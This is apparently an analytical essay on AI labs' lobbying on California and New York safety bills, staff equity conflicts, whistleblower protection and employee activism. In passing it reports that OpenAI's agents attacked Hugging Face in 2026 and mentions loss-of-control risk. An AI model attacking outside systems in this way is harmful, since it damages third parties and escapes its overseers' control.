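Most of these requests would have weakened the bill. Slower incident reports would have left the government less time to react, and an employee who reported a danger that the company's plan didn't mention might have had no protection under the bill. Anthropic did ask for more openness in one respect. The July text had developers file their safety plans with the state, and Anthropic wanted them to publish a version.

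Anthropic's preference for liability over enforcement in advance is particularly weak against existential risk. The threat of a lawsuit may make a company more careful about a cyberattack that costs $500 million, because the company would still exist to pay. It can't deter anyone from causing human extinction, because there would be no court afterwards. Companies would still have to publish a plan beforehand, but under Anthropic's proposal each company would decide what its plan contained.

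Anthropic also argued that much of the opposition to SB 1047 came from provisions with little connection to catastrophes, such as rules on the pricing of computing power, and that removing them would win the bill more support. A weaker law would reduce risk more than a strict bill that never passed. SB 1047 didn't become law, so it's hard to say whether Anthropic's changes improved its chances.

### Two letters on the same day

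In the August letter, which Dario Amodei signed, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was "not certain of this". The letter did not endorse the bill, but it contained points that supporters could use. Anthropic said that a company like itself could manage the cost of complying. It pointed out that nothing stopped a lab from misleading the public about its safety tests and that the bill would fix this. It expected AI systems to become capable of serious misuse in perhaps one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

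OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of the national security dangers, and because differing state laws would slow innovation and might drive engineers out of California (OpenAI, 2024). Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company hadn't criticised a single provision. OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules about chemical, biological and nuclear threats, but it didn't say which of the bill's precautions were wrong.

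A preference for federal law is reasonable if a federal alternative exists. OpenAI listed three bills in Congress that it supported. One gave formal backing to the US AI Safety Institute, which tested models with the companies' cooperation, and the others dealt with access to research computing and with AI education. By OpenAI's description, none required a lab to publish a safety plan or submit to an audit. If California had followed OpenAI's advice, the labs would have gone on making voluntary commitments. Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters raising concerns, and Meta said the California bill would make the state a worse place to develop AI, according to ThePrint.

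Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quoted his worry that the bill would create a "false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models. He also wrote in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. OpenAI had expressed a similar concern for the industry, but it had not objected to the bill's focus on large models. Members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had also urged a veto. This evidence doesn't show how much any one letter mattered.

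### SB 53 and the laws that followed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for recommendations, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53. A press release from the California State Senate described the bill as making the labs' voluntary commitments law, so that every large developer would have to do what some had already promised.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, saying that it would prefer a federal law but that powerful AI wouldn't "wait for consensus in Washington". KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. By then the state senate had passed a version 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), and Wiener had last amended the text three days before. The endorsement may have mattered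 more to the governor, who had vetoed the previous attempt, because it would have made it harder for him to argue that no serious AI company could accept this one.

In August 2025, OpenAI instead asked Newsom to treat a lab as complying with California's requirements if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. This might have spared labs some duplicate paperwork, but it would also have let a federal agreement, whose terms the public might never see, replace duties that California could enforce.

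Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described it as the first state law to make large developers publish details of how they prevent risks to public safety. Anthropic was the first major AI company to say how it would comply, in a plan that covered biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and loss of control of an AI system.

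SB 53 looks a lot like the bill Anthropic wanted in 2024. Labs choose what goes into their safety plans but have to publish them, and they generally get 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law doesn't require outside audits. It still puts stronger duties on labs than they would have without it, and Anthropic helped. SB 1047 would have gone further. Whether Anthropic's 2024 requests count against the company depends on whether a bill like SB 1047 could have become law with more support from the industry, or whether the governor would have vetoed anything stronger than SB 53.

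New York followed with the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 after changes that brought it closer to California's law. Anthropic took no official position while the legislature considered the bill, although its co-founder Jack Clark complained that it was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. After the signing, Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support for the law and repeated that they wanted a federal standard. Because this support came after the signing, it required little sacrifice and isn't much evidence about either company's influence.

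### Federal law instead of state law

A federal law can stop states from making their own rules, which lawyers call pre-emption. The effect of pre-emption on existential risk depends on what replaces the state rules. A strict national law would cover every lab in the country, but if Congress blocks state laws without replacing them, the labs would have no binding duties.

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to relieve companies of state AI laws if they voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. That summer, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in *The New York Times*, calling it "far too blunt", and proposed a national requirement for labs to publish their safety practices. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, so his article can hardly have decided the result. Still, the article is a clear example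 of a lab opposing a measure that would have freed it from state regulation.

Anthropic's draft federal bill of autumn 2026 is harder to reconcile with this record, because it would have stopped states from requiring the safety plans that the company had endorsed in California a year earlier. The bill would have let the government halt a training run, a stronger power than any in SB 53, though the government might not have been able to meet the conditions for using it in time. Anthropic's defenders can say that one national law is better than several state ones. A cautious applicant would want to know whether the company would still support the bill if Congress made it easier to halt a training run.

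That September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety, but nobody can enforce the promises in court. Outside audits would improve on SB 53 if the companies carry them out. But an accord like this can give lawmakers a reason to put off a binding law. OpenAI had cited earlier voluntary commitments when it opposed SB 1047.

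Ellen's prediction fits OpenAI's record until 2025 fairly well. The company said it favoured regulation in principle, then opposed or tried to soften the state bills that would have bound it. Anthropic's record fits neither prediction. It asked for weaker duties in 2024, then supported real ones in 2025 and resisted a ban on state laws, even though the ban would have suited it commercially. A year later, however, it proposed to take one of those duties away from the states. The labs differ too much to judge a job by "lab lobbying" as a whole.

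### Money and subpoenas

Political donations show a similar division. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and opposes pre-emption unless Congress passes something stronger.

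Lawmakers may treat a donation from Brockman, OpenAI's president, as the company's position, even though it doesn't establish that. The threat of an expensive campaign can also influence politicians who never become targets. A policy employee's arguments for stricter rules may therefore affect lawmakers less than an executive's donation to the other side.

In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI also alarmed its critics by sending subpoenas to several nonprofits that had spoken against it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, wrote that October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for documents, including his private messages with legislators. Jason Kwon, the executive who had signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, answered that Encode had backed Musk's side in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such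 groups. Encode said Musk wasn't funding it. Subpoenas are normal in a lawsuit, and OpenAI had some reason to ask about Musk, but it is less clear why it needed a nonprofit's correspondence with lawmakers about a safety bill. Small organisations may not have the lawyers to answer such demands, so the subpoenas could discourage groups from campaigning for regulation, whatever OpenAI intended.

### How companies influence the rules

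Public letters are only a small part of lobbying. To learn about the rest, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in early 2024, including current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They studied regulatory capture, which happens when an industry's influence leads to a policy that serves the industry at the public's expense. Under this definition, a company that persuades a government to do something useful hasn't captured it.

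The experts worried most that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Few expected labs to seek strict rules to shut out competitors, which is the older theory of capture and part of what Ellen suspected. One thought such barriers hardly mattered when a single training run might cost a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator for other reasons, agrees that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such rules in recent decades.

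Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence. A company sets the agenda when it influences which dangers officials think about, or offers its own practices as the natural model for a law. One example was Anthropic's scaling policy. Some experts feared that such policies effectively decide in advance what regulation will look like, and SB 53 later turned the labs' voluntary practices into legal duties. Wei and colleagues add that this influence isn't always harmful. A law that copies a good voluntary practice may be good too.

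Interviewees mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in thirteen interviews, influence through universities that depend on companies for money and computing power in ten, and companies withholding or selecting information in nine. Wei and colleagues also cite news reports that many companies which support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A lab's published letters may therefore make its lobbying look better than it is.

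In one of the interviews, a former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more about them than the government does. The staffer also thought that having more technical experts in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme regulation less likely. Whether this reduces risk depends on the regulation. An adviser who explains that a test can't measure what a bill assumes it measures may save lawmakers from a useless rule, or may help kill a bill that somebody could have repaired. The staffer recalled testimony from former officials hired by a cryptocurrency exchange, which mixed real expertise with points that suited the company. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a more general complaint, that lawmakers who know they lack expertise seek it from companies with a stake in the answer.

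The study can't show how often lobbying changed a policy. Wei and colleagues didn't interview anyone then working at a company that develops general-purpose AI, chose their experts partly through personal referrals, and deliberately left out cases where industry influence helped the public, so the study couldn't have found the good that 80,000 Hours hoped for. They also conducted the interviews before the fight over SB 1047. Most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that companies had.

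Written comments to federal agencies are easier to study. American agencies usually invite public comment when they plan a rule or want information. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 such requests about AI and counted the evidence each one cited. Comparing comments of equal length, they found that businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and law. This counts against the idea that companies win by overwhelming regulators with technical studies, at least in public comments. The study doesn't cover what companies tell officials in private meetings.

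For a policy researcher or technical adviser at a lab, this finding is mildly encouraging. Officials value data, according to a survey of former environmental regulators that Tran and colleagues cite, and businesses seem to provide less of it than they could. A lab has test results that no university can produce, so an employee who gets them into a public comment gives officials additional evidence. But regulators often acknowledge comments without acting on them. In a study of 854 federal rules that Tran and colleagues also cite, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

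### Two researchers who left OpenAI

Policy research is the public policy work most likely to help regardless of what the company lobbies for, as long as the company lets its researchers publish. Two researchers left OpenAI partly because they doubted it would let researchers publish.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, left in October 2024 after six years at the company. He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready for AGI. He wanted to work on problems that affect the whole industry, with more independence and more freedom to publish. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed what it released, that he found it hard to publish on every topic he considered important, though he accepted that a company has to set some limits. OpenAI said it fully supported his decision and that he could have a wider impact outside.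 It offered his next project funding and early access to models, but he was wary of accepting because that might compromise his independence. The company moved the rest of his team to other groups.

Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025. *WIRED* reported that in a parting message to colleagues he described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. Others told the magazine that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. Kwon wrote to staff that the company should talk about hard subjects, but should also build solutions and not only publish research about problems, because it puts AI into the world. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research since hiring a chief economist in 2024.

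Cunningham studied jobs and productivity, so his experience doesn't prove that OpenAI suppressed research on existential risk. Brundage's complaint is more relevant, but he described slow reviews and constraints and didn't accuse the company of falsifying anything. Still, both were unusually well placed to do policy research inside a lab, and both concluded that they could do it better elsewhere. A policy researcher gains less than a safety researcher from being inside a lab, unless the research depends on data that only the lab has.

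### One employee's share in a position

A good policy employee could in principle reduce existential risk more than most safety researchers do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a law would lower the chance of an existential catastrophe by half a percentage point, and that an employee makes the law 1 percentage point more likely to pass. She reduces the risk by 0.005 percentage points, two and a half times as much as the average safety researcher in the earlier example. If her employer opposes the law and she makes it 1 percentage point less likely to pass, she increases the risk by the same amount.

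Outsiders can rarely tell whether policy staff changed a lab's position. Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's lead on state and local policy, signed its letter of July 2024, and Amodei signed the August letter. Neither letter shows who proposed moving the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days, or whether anyone argued for keeping it short. If an employee talks her company out of opposing a bill and it stays silent, outsiders see no sign of her influence. An employee may also take credit for a position that the chief executive had already chosen.

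The effect on lawmakers is just as hard to isolate. They hear from several companies, campaign groups and other politicians at once, and may have planned an amendment before any lab asked for it. A lobbyist may know only that she sent a letter and that the governor signed the bill, whereas a safety researcher can at least publish a method and see whether other people use it.

Applicants can learn more from a lab's past behaviour than from the job description. They can read what the lab asked lawmakers to change, check whether it accepted any burdensome duty, and ask in the interview whether policy staff have ever changed its position. 80,000 Hours lists effective lobbying among the things a responsible lab could do to reduce risk. By 2025 Anthropic had given applicants some reason to hope they could do such work there, although its later draft bill weakened that reason. OpenAI asked California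 not to pass a binding safety law in 2024, so someone who joined that year to lobby for such laws would have disagreed with the company's position.

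## How pay, colleagues and company rules affect judgement

Many safety jobs reduce risk only if the people in them will report that a model is dangerous when their employer would rather hear that it is safe. Labs pay these people partly in shares, surround them with colleagues who believe in the company, and control much of what they can publish. An employee who disagrees with her lab can argue or leave, but she may also gradually stop disagreeing. These pressures can do damage even if nobody lies, because tests of whether a model is dangerous often give unclear results, as Anthropic found with biology, and a slight bias can decide how someone interprets them.

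### How shares reward staying and releasing

Labs commonly pay staff partly in options, which give the holder the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now. The options Anthropic granted in 2024 had an average price of $1.30, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, as Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported, so an option at the average price was worth almost $82 before tax. Options vest, meaning that employees earn them gradually by staying at the company. Under a common four-year schedule, somebody who leaves after two years loses half of them.

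At the end of September, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. The remaining $46 billion depended on people keeping their jobs. This unvested portion averages almost $9 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees, although the filing doesn't show who holds what.

Vesting therefore makes resigning expensive. 80,000 Hours writes that some people at labs don't leave as soon as they think they should. Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for shares in private companies, said that Anthropic had very low staff turnover and that people had been deterred from leaving by the money they would lose, according to 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026). People may also stay because they like the work and trust the company, so low turnover can't show how much the money matters.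 The money doesn't stop everyone from leaving, since Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September before his equity had vested.

Vested shares create a different conflict, because their value depends on the company's success. Suppose a researcher owns $10 million of shares and advises delaying a release. If the delay lowers the share price by 5%, she loses $500,000. If her advice makes the delay only 10 percentage points more likely, it costs her $50,000 on average. The conflict is largest for the people with the most say in the company's decisions. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so a 5% fall would cost each of them over $1 billion.

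Shareholders also have reason to want good security, because a theft of model weights or another attack like the one on Hugging Face could lower the share price. But the price gives nobody much reason to prevent human extinction, since no investor could profit from having predicted it.

Staff can reduce this conflict of interest by selling shares, but only slowly. In May 2025 Anthropic let people with at least two years' service sell up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The company's valuation has since risen more than twentyfold, so anyone who sold to avoid the conflict gave up a large gain. After the listing, employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and another 35% after the annual results. For later sales, most must fix the number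 of shares, the price and the date at least 30 days ahead. These rules discourage insider trading, but they also leave much of an employee's wealth tied to the share price when she sees a frightening test result and has to decide what to recommend.

### Whether people who judge risk should own shares

When Joe Carlsmith announced he was joining Anthropic, a commenter asked why he felt comfortable accepting equity. The commenter thought people who evaluate AI models should, as a basic precaution, not stand to lose huge sums if they find that further training is unsafe.

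An Anthropic employee who holds equity replied that it barely affects his decisions. He said that when he argues inside the company for something commercially costly, he doesn't notice his shares influencing him, and may never have thought about them then. He thought his social circle and his secure, prestigious job biased him far more. Somebody answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about the money is weak evidence that it doesn't affect him. The employee conceded that outsiders needn't believe him. The first commenter added that it will rarely be obvious that humanity's survival depends on a particular decision, and that even honourable people rationalise when things are ambiguous.

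The employee had made a legally binding pledge to give half his equity to charity. Anthropic gives three shares for each one its earlier employees donate, for donations of up to half their equity. It matches later employees' donations one for one, up to a quarter of their equity. About half of the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

A pledge doesn't remove the conflict for somebody who cares what the money will do. Suppose an early employee has $10 million of shares and pledges half. With the match, her charities will get $20 million and she will keep $5 million. If the share price falls by 5%, she loses $250,000 and her charities lose $1 million. The employee in the discussion said his colleagues will give far more than he can to causes he supports, so he would have nearly as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to prosper if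 he owned nothing. If he is right, his conflict is much larger than his own shares suggest, and refusing equity would do little to free him from it.

Employees may have pledged about $23 billion to charity, and the company's match could add $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit, and will add another 2% if the share price rises by more than half, to about $124.50. At that price, the extra shares would be worth roughly $42 billion. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible could therefore have an unselfish reason to dislike a delay.

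Carlsmith agreed the conflict was real and said he really didn't want it to lead him to increase existential risk. He accepted the equity anyway, at least for the time being. He might donate some of it, but he also wanted security, the freedom to change jobs or fund his own projects, and money to help his family. He planned to keep his spending low enough to afford to leave, and to give up the shares later if his role made that seem right.

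He also wasn't sure what rule would be best for everyone. If safety staff gave up their equity without compensation, they would earn much less than capabilities staff, which could push good researchers towards capabilities work. A lab could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash. They would still have a salary to protect, but a delay would no longer cost them money directly.

Anthropic already applies a similar rule to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to represent the public interest. Anthropic says the trustees hold no shares and are paid only for their time and service. NPR reports that they can appoint four of the company's seven directors, but that the seven co-founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and win a majority of shareholder votes. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could unite against the trustees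 in a fight over whether to hold back a model. The trustees' independence would then protect the public only if enough shareholders accepted the loss from holding it back.

### Biases that people don't notice

Psychologists have tested whether people can set such interests aside. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, describes an experiment in which students estimated the value of a fictional company. They all read the same information, but some played the seller's auditor and others the buyer's. When the researchers then asked for the company's true value and rewarded accuracy, the sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors did.

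In another experiment, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous cases. Some imagined they had been hired by the company under audit, and others imagined they had been hired by a different firm that did business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules.

These results support the commenter who doubted that people can see their own motives. They also give some support to the employee who thought money wasn't his main problem, because the professional auditors had nothing to gain from pleasing a client they only imagined. Giving up shares wouldn't remove a bias that comes from being on the company's side. The experiments can't show how strong the effect would be among people who took a safety job because they fear AI and who may want to find danger. A lab can reduce the problem by letting outsiders judge the same test results, provided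 they don't fear losing access if they reach an unwelcome conclusion.

### Drift, selection and learning

In 80,000 Hours' survey, Expert 1 noticed that people at labs tend to have or develop the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that this came largely from motivated reasoning and conforming to colleagues. Expert 4 could easily imagine somebody joining OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, making friends with AI researchers and coming to admire the systems. That person could end up thinking the risk is overblown without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start.

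Researchers who agree with their colleagues at a lab gain friendship, trust and an easier working day. This could affect which problems they choose to study as well as how they judge a model, because someone who thinks alignment is easy has little reason to look for the hardest failures.

Selection could produce the same pattern without anybody changing their mind. Suppose a lab makes offers to 50 people who are very worried about AI and 50 who aren't. If 10 of the worried people accept and 30 of the others do, three quarters of the new staff won't be very worried on their first day. If half the worried staff then resign and everyone else stays, that share rises to six sevenths. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about the colleagues an applicant meets, who will mostly be honest about the good their work does but have their jobs partly because they believe in the company.

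Insiders might also have learned something true, since they work with the models every day and see results that outsiders don't. Carlsmith refused to promise that his views would never move closer to those of his new colleagues, because he had no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. He had published his main views on AI before he joined, so he and others can at least check what has changed.

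Somebody could separate these explanations only by recording people's views before they join a lab and again a few years later, and doing the same with people who turned down offers. If only those who joined became less worried, they should be able to name the evidence that changed their minds, unless it is confidential. The survey's experts offered impressions, which can't settle the question. Insiders can also become more worried, as many did in 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face.

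Remmelt Ellen blames biased judgement on long hours as well as like-minded colleagues. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, he describes a lab researcher who offered to read his outline of the AGI control problem but never got back to him. This single case is weak evidence of biased judgement. A commenter on the piece argued that employees can also influence their colleagues, because beliefs in an organisation tend to converge, and a persuasive person who fears AI will shift them. The commenter thought a worried engineer might persuade people more easily than safety staff, because colleagues expect safety staff to worry.

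The advice in the survey is mostly about staying in touch with outsiders. Expert 1 would be most excited by alignment researchers who spend part of their careers inside labs and part outside. Expert 4 favoured taking a capabilities job to learn skills only if the person kept friends who worried about existential risk and kept reading about it. 80,000 Hours advises lab employees to have some friends whose income doesn't depend on the company.

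### What staff can say and what managers can change

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign although he thought it would cost him most of his family's wealth. The journalist Kelsey Piper made the terms public in Vox, and after an outcry OpenAI dropped them and said it wouldn't take anybody's vested equity. Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company was removing them and that people who had signed them were free to say so.

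These terms rewarded silence, so anyone judging a lab by what its former staff said before mid-2024 may be missing the strongest criticism. 80,000 Hours warns that labs could still pressure people after they leave.

Current employees face rules on publishing. Before Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he agreed that the company would have to approve writing about his work there. He could publish anything else, including his views on AI, if he made clear that he wasn't speaking for Anthropic. He also planned to tell its communications staff what he intended to write. He expected informal pressure too, and said that being unable to write what he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. A new graduate with no public following will have more trouble negotiating such terms.

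Requiring company approval to publish research can distort which findings the public sees, and two policy researchers left OpenAI partly for this reason. But some critics of labs want them to publish less. Expert 5 in the survey wrote that "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting", because published advances help everybody build more dangerous systems. Stopping a lab from revealing a better training method may lower the risk, but stopping it from revealing that its safety tests failed probably raises it. An applicant can ask a lab who makes these decisions, and whether it has ever published a safety result that hurt a product.

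Managers can also reassign researchers to product work, although Ellen's report that this happened at DeepMind is secondhand and unconfirmed. Reassignment can also go the other way, as in 2026, when Anthropic moved capabilities engineers into safety and security. 80,000 Hours advises people to notice when their role changes and to act if it no longer serves the purpose they took it for.

### Whistleblower protection by December 2026

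California's SB 53 bars labs from punishing some employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. Labs also can't forbid these reports by contract. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who made the report each month what they are doing about it.

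SB 53's protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects them if they go to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act, but not if they go to a journalist or an outside researcher. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired were suspected of telling an outside researcher about model designs, so SB 53 would probably not have helped them even if their concerns were right.

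Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government. Now that Anthropic is a public company, federal law also protects its staff if they report suspected shareholder fraud, which might include a false statement to investors about safety. In Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, the law protects workers who reasonably believe somebody's health or safety is in danger and report it through the proper channels. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act.

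The law can protect a whistleblower from dismissal without protecting her career. Her lab may stop trusting her with sensitive work, as Joe Rogero expects, and she may find it hard to prove why. She also has to decide that the evidence is strong enough to report, so the law helps least if her pay or colleagues have already persuaded her that it isn't.

### Researchers and policy staff

Equity probably puts more pressure on technical researchers than on policy staff, because labs pay technical talent especially well. Researchers also depend on managers for computing power, and those who keep delivering bad news might fear getting less. But they can sometimes point to a failed test that others can repeat, which makes their conclusion harder for them or their colleagues to dismiss.

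Internal governance staff are closest to the decisions that could lower the share price. A person who advises on a release often has to interpret unclear evidence while executives and large shareholders wait for the answer. California's SB 53 does at least give many of these staff whistleblower protections.

Public policy staff would have a conflict of interest even if they owned no shares, because they help shape the rules that will bind their employer. A lobbyist who argues for a company's position every day may come to believe it, and she has no test results to check it against. Approval rules also affect policy researchers more than technical ones, because policy findings are about the company's effects on the world and can embarrass it even when they reveal no technical secrets. SB 53 probably doesn't cover most of them. If they later seek government jobs, a natural next step, their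 new employer may worry about their past work, particularly if they still own shares.

### Advisers and critics

80,000 Hours has a conflict of interest too, which it discloses. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president. She is also one of the company's seven co-founders, so her stake is now worth more than $20 billion. In a forum discussion, someone guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused. He replied that selling the shares was his wife's decision and that they carried important voting rights.

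An adviser with this tie could be tempted to make lab jobs look better than they are. However, 80,000 Hours became more critical of labs when it revised its advice in 2024, which is evidence against a simple bias in their favour. Some of the survey's experts may work for labs, but they are anonymous, so readers can't check them for similar conflicts. In 2023, Ellen warned 80,000 Hours to be careful with career advice from researchers whose money comes from technology companies.

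Disclosing a conflict of interest is a weak remedy for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised didn't correct for the exaggeration enough.

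Critics have incentives too. If Rogero at MIRI or Holly Elmore at PauseAI US decided that safety jobs at labs do a lot of good, they might lose supporters, friends and perhaps their jobs. They have far less money at stake than people at Anthropic, but one commenter on Carlsmith's post thought that AI pessimists are also biased by having friends who all believe the same thing.

Anthropic's wealth may soon put the opposite pressure on critics. TechCrunch interviews relayed by UA.News suggest that much of the money employees donate will go to effective altruist and AI safety organisations. Many of the donors can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, but nonprofits are already preparing. A group that hopes for such a gift might hesitate to tell people not to work at Anthropic. But some employees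 disagree with the company and might fund its opponents, so the effect will depend on which groups get money once donors can sell or give away their shares.

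## Speaking out, resigning and lending the lab a good name

A safety researcher can affect existential risk even if her research produces no results. Her presence at a lab may reassure recruits, customers and politicians, who reason that people so afraid of AI wouldn't work for a reckless company. She can also tell the public that AI is dangerous, or resign and explain why. Some people think these effects matter more than the work the lab pays her for.

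### What a lab gains from worried staff

Remmelt Ellen's argument about safetywashing suggests that a lab under attack will point to its safety work. Anthropic did so in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson answered that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy, although in February it had dropped the policy's requirement to pause. Two years earlier, OpenAI responded similarly to critics among its own staff, telling the New York Post (2024) that it was proud of its safety record.

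These replies rely on the work of safety and governance staff, so the staff do help defend the company's image. It is harder to say whether the replies convinced anybody. Ellen also conceded that outsiders can't tell a good safety team from a mediocre one, so an unknown researcher adds almost nothing to a lab's reputation.

A well-known employee adds more to a lab's reputation. Readers who had trusted Joe Carlsmith's writing on AI risk for years could take his move to Anthropic as a recommendation, although he said when he announced it that the company might play a part in human extinction. A researcher who discusses her work on a podcast without mentioning that she would like the whole industry to stop may give listeners the impression that scientists have the danger under control. A lab that lets its staff voice such views in public gets less undeserved credit from employing them.

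### If a whole community refused

In Ellen's collective version of the argument, everyone who worries about existential risk declines these jobs and gives the same reason. Their refusal would signal to the public that the labs' plans are unsafe, regardless of what any one researcher would have added at a lab. Politicians might wonder why a company that promises to make superintelligence safe can't hire anyone who worries about it.

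The usual reply is that the lab would fill the posts with people who worry less. Suppose that half of the 500 safety staff in the earlier invented example are unusually careful, and that each of them removes 0.002 percentage points of risk. If all 250 refuse to work there and their replacements remove half as much, the risk rises by 0.25 points. The invented law in the lobbying example would lower the risk by 0.5 points, so the refusal would have to make that law 50 percentage points more likely to pass to offset the increase.

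That calculation assumes that the 250 do nothing useful elsewhere. If they can remove half as much risk by working at a nonprofit or a government institute as they did inside the lab, their refusal does not increase risk overall, even if the public never hears of it. The reply is therefore strongest for work that people can do only inside a lab, such as testing a safety method on the company's own models.

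A refusal also has to be public to have this effect. Even a large one might be hard for outsiders to notice, because much of the work of training a model to follow instructions looks like alignment research to a politician. Most people who do that work aren't thinking about extinction and would stay, so the lab could still present them as alignment researchers. Resignations are easier to see, particularly if many people leave at once and say why. Nobody has organised a refusal or a mass resignation on this scale, so there is no case to learn from.

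### The employees' letter of July 2026

Lab employees have spoken out together without resigning. On July 28, 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted on Reece's blog, 2026).

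Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark signed. Fortune (2026) also listed OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. More than 1,300 people had signed by early September.

OpenAI supported the aim as a company. In a statement that appears in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that the world might need to pace AI development "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to US government-led work on the tools. Anthropic had gone at least as far in June, when it called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported. The signatures of senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta don't commit either company.

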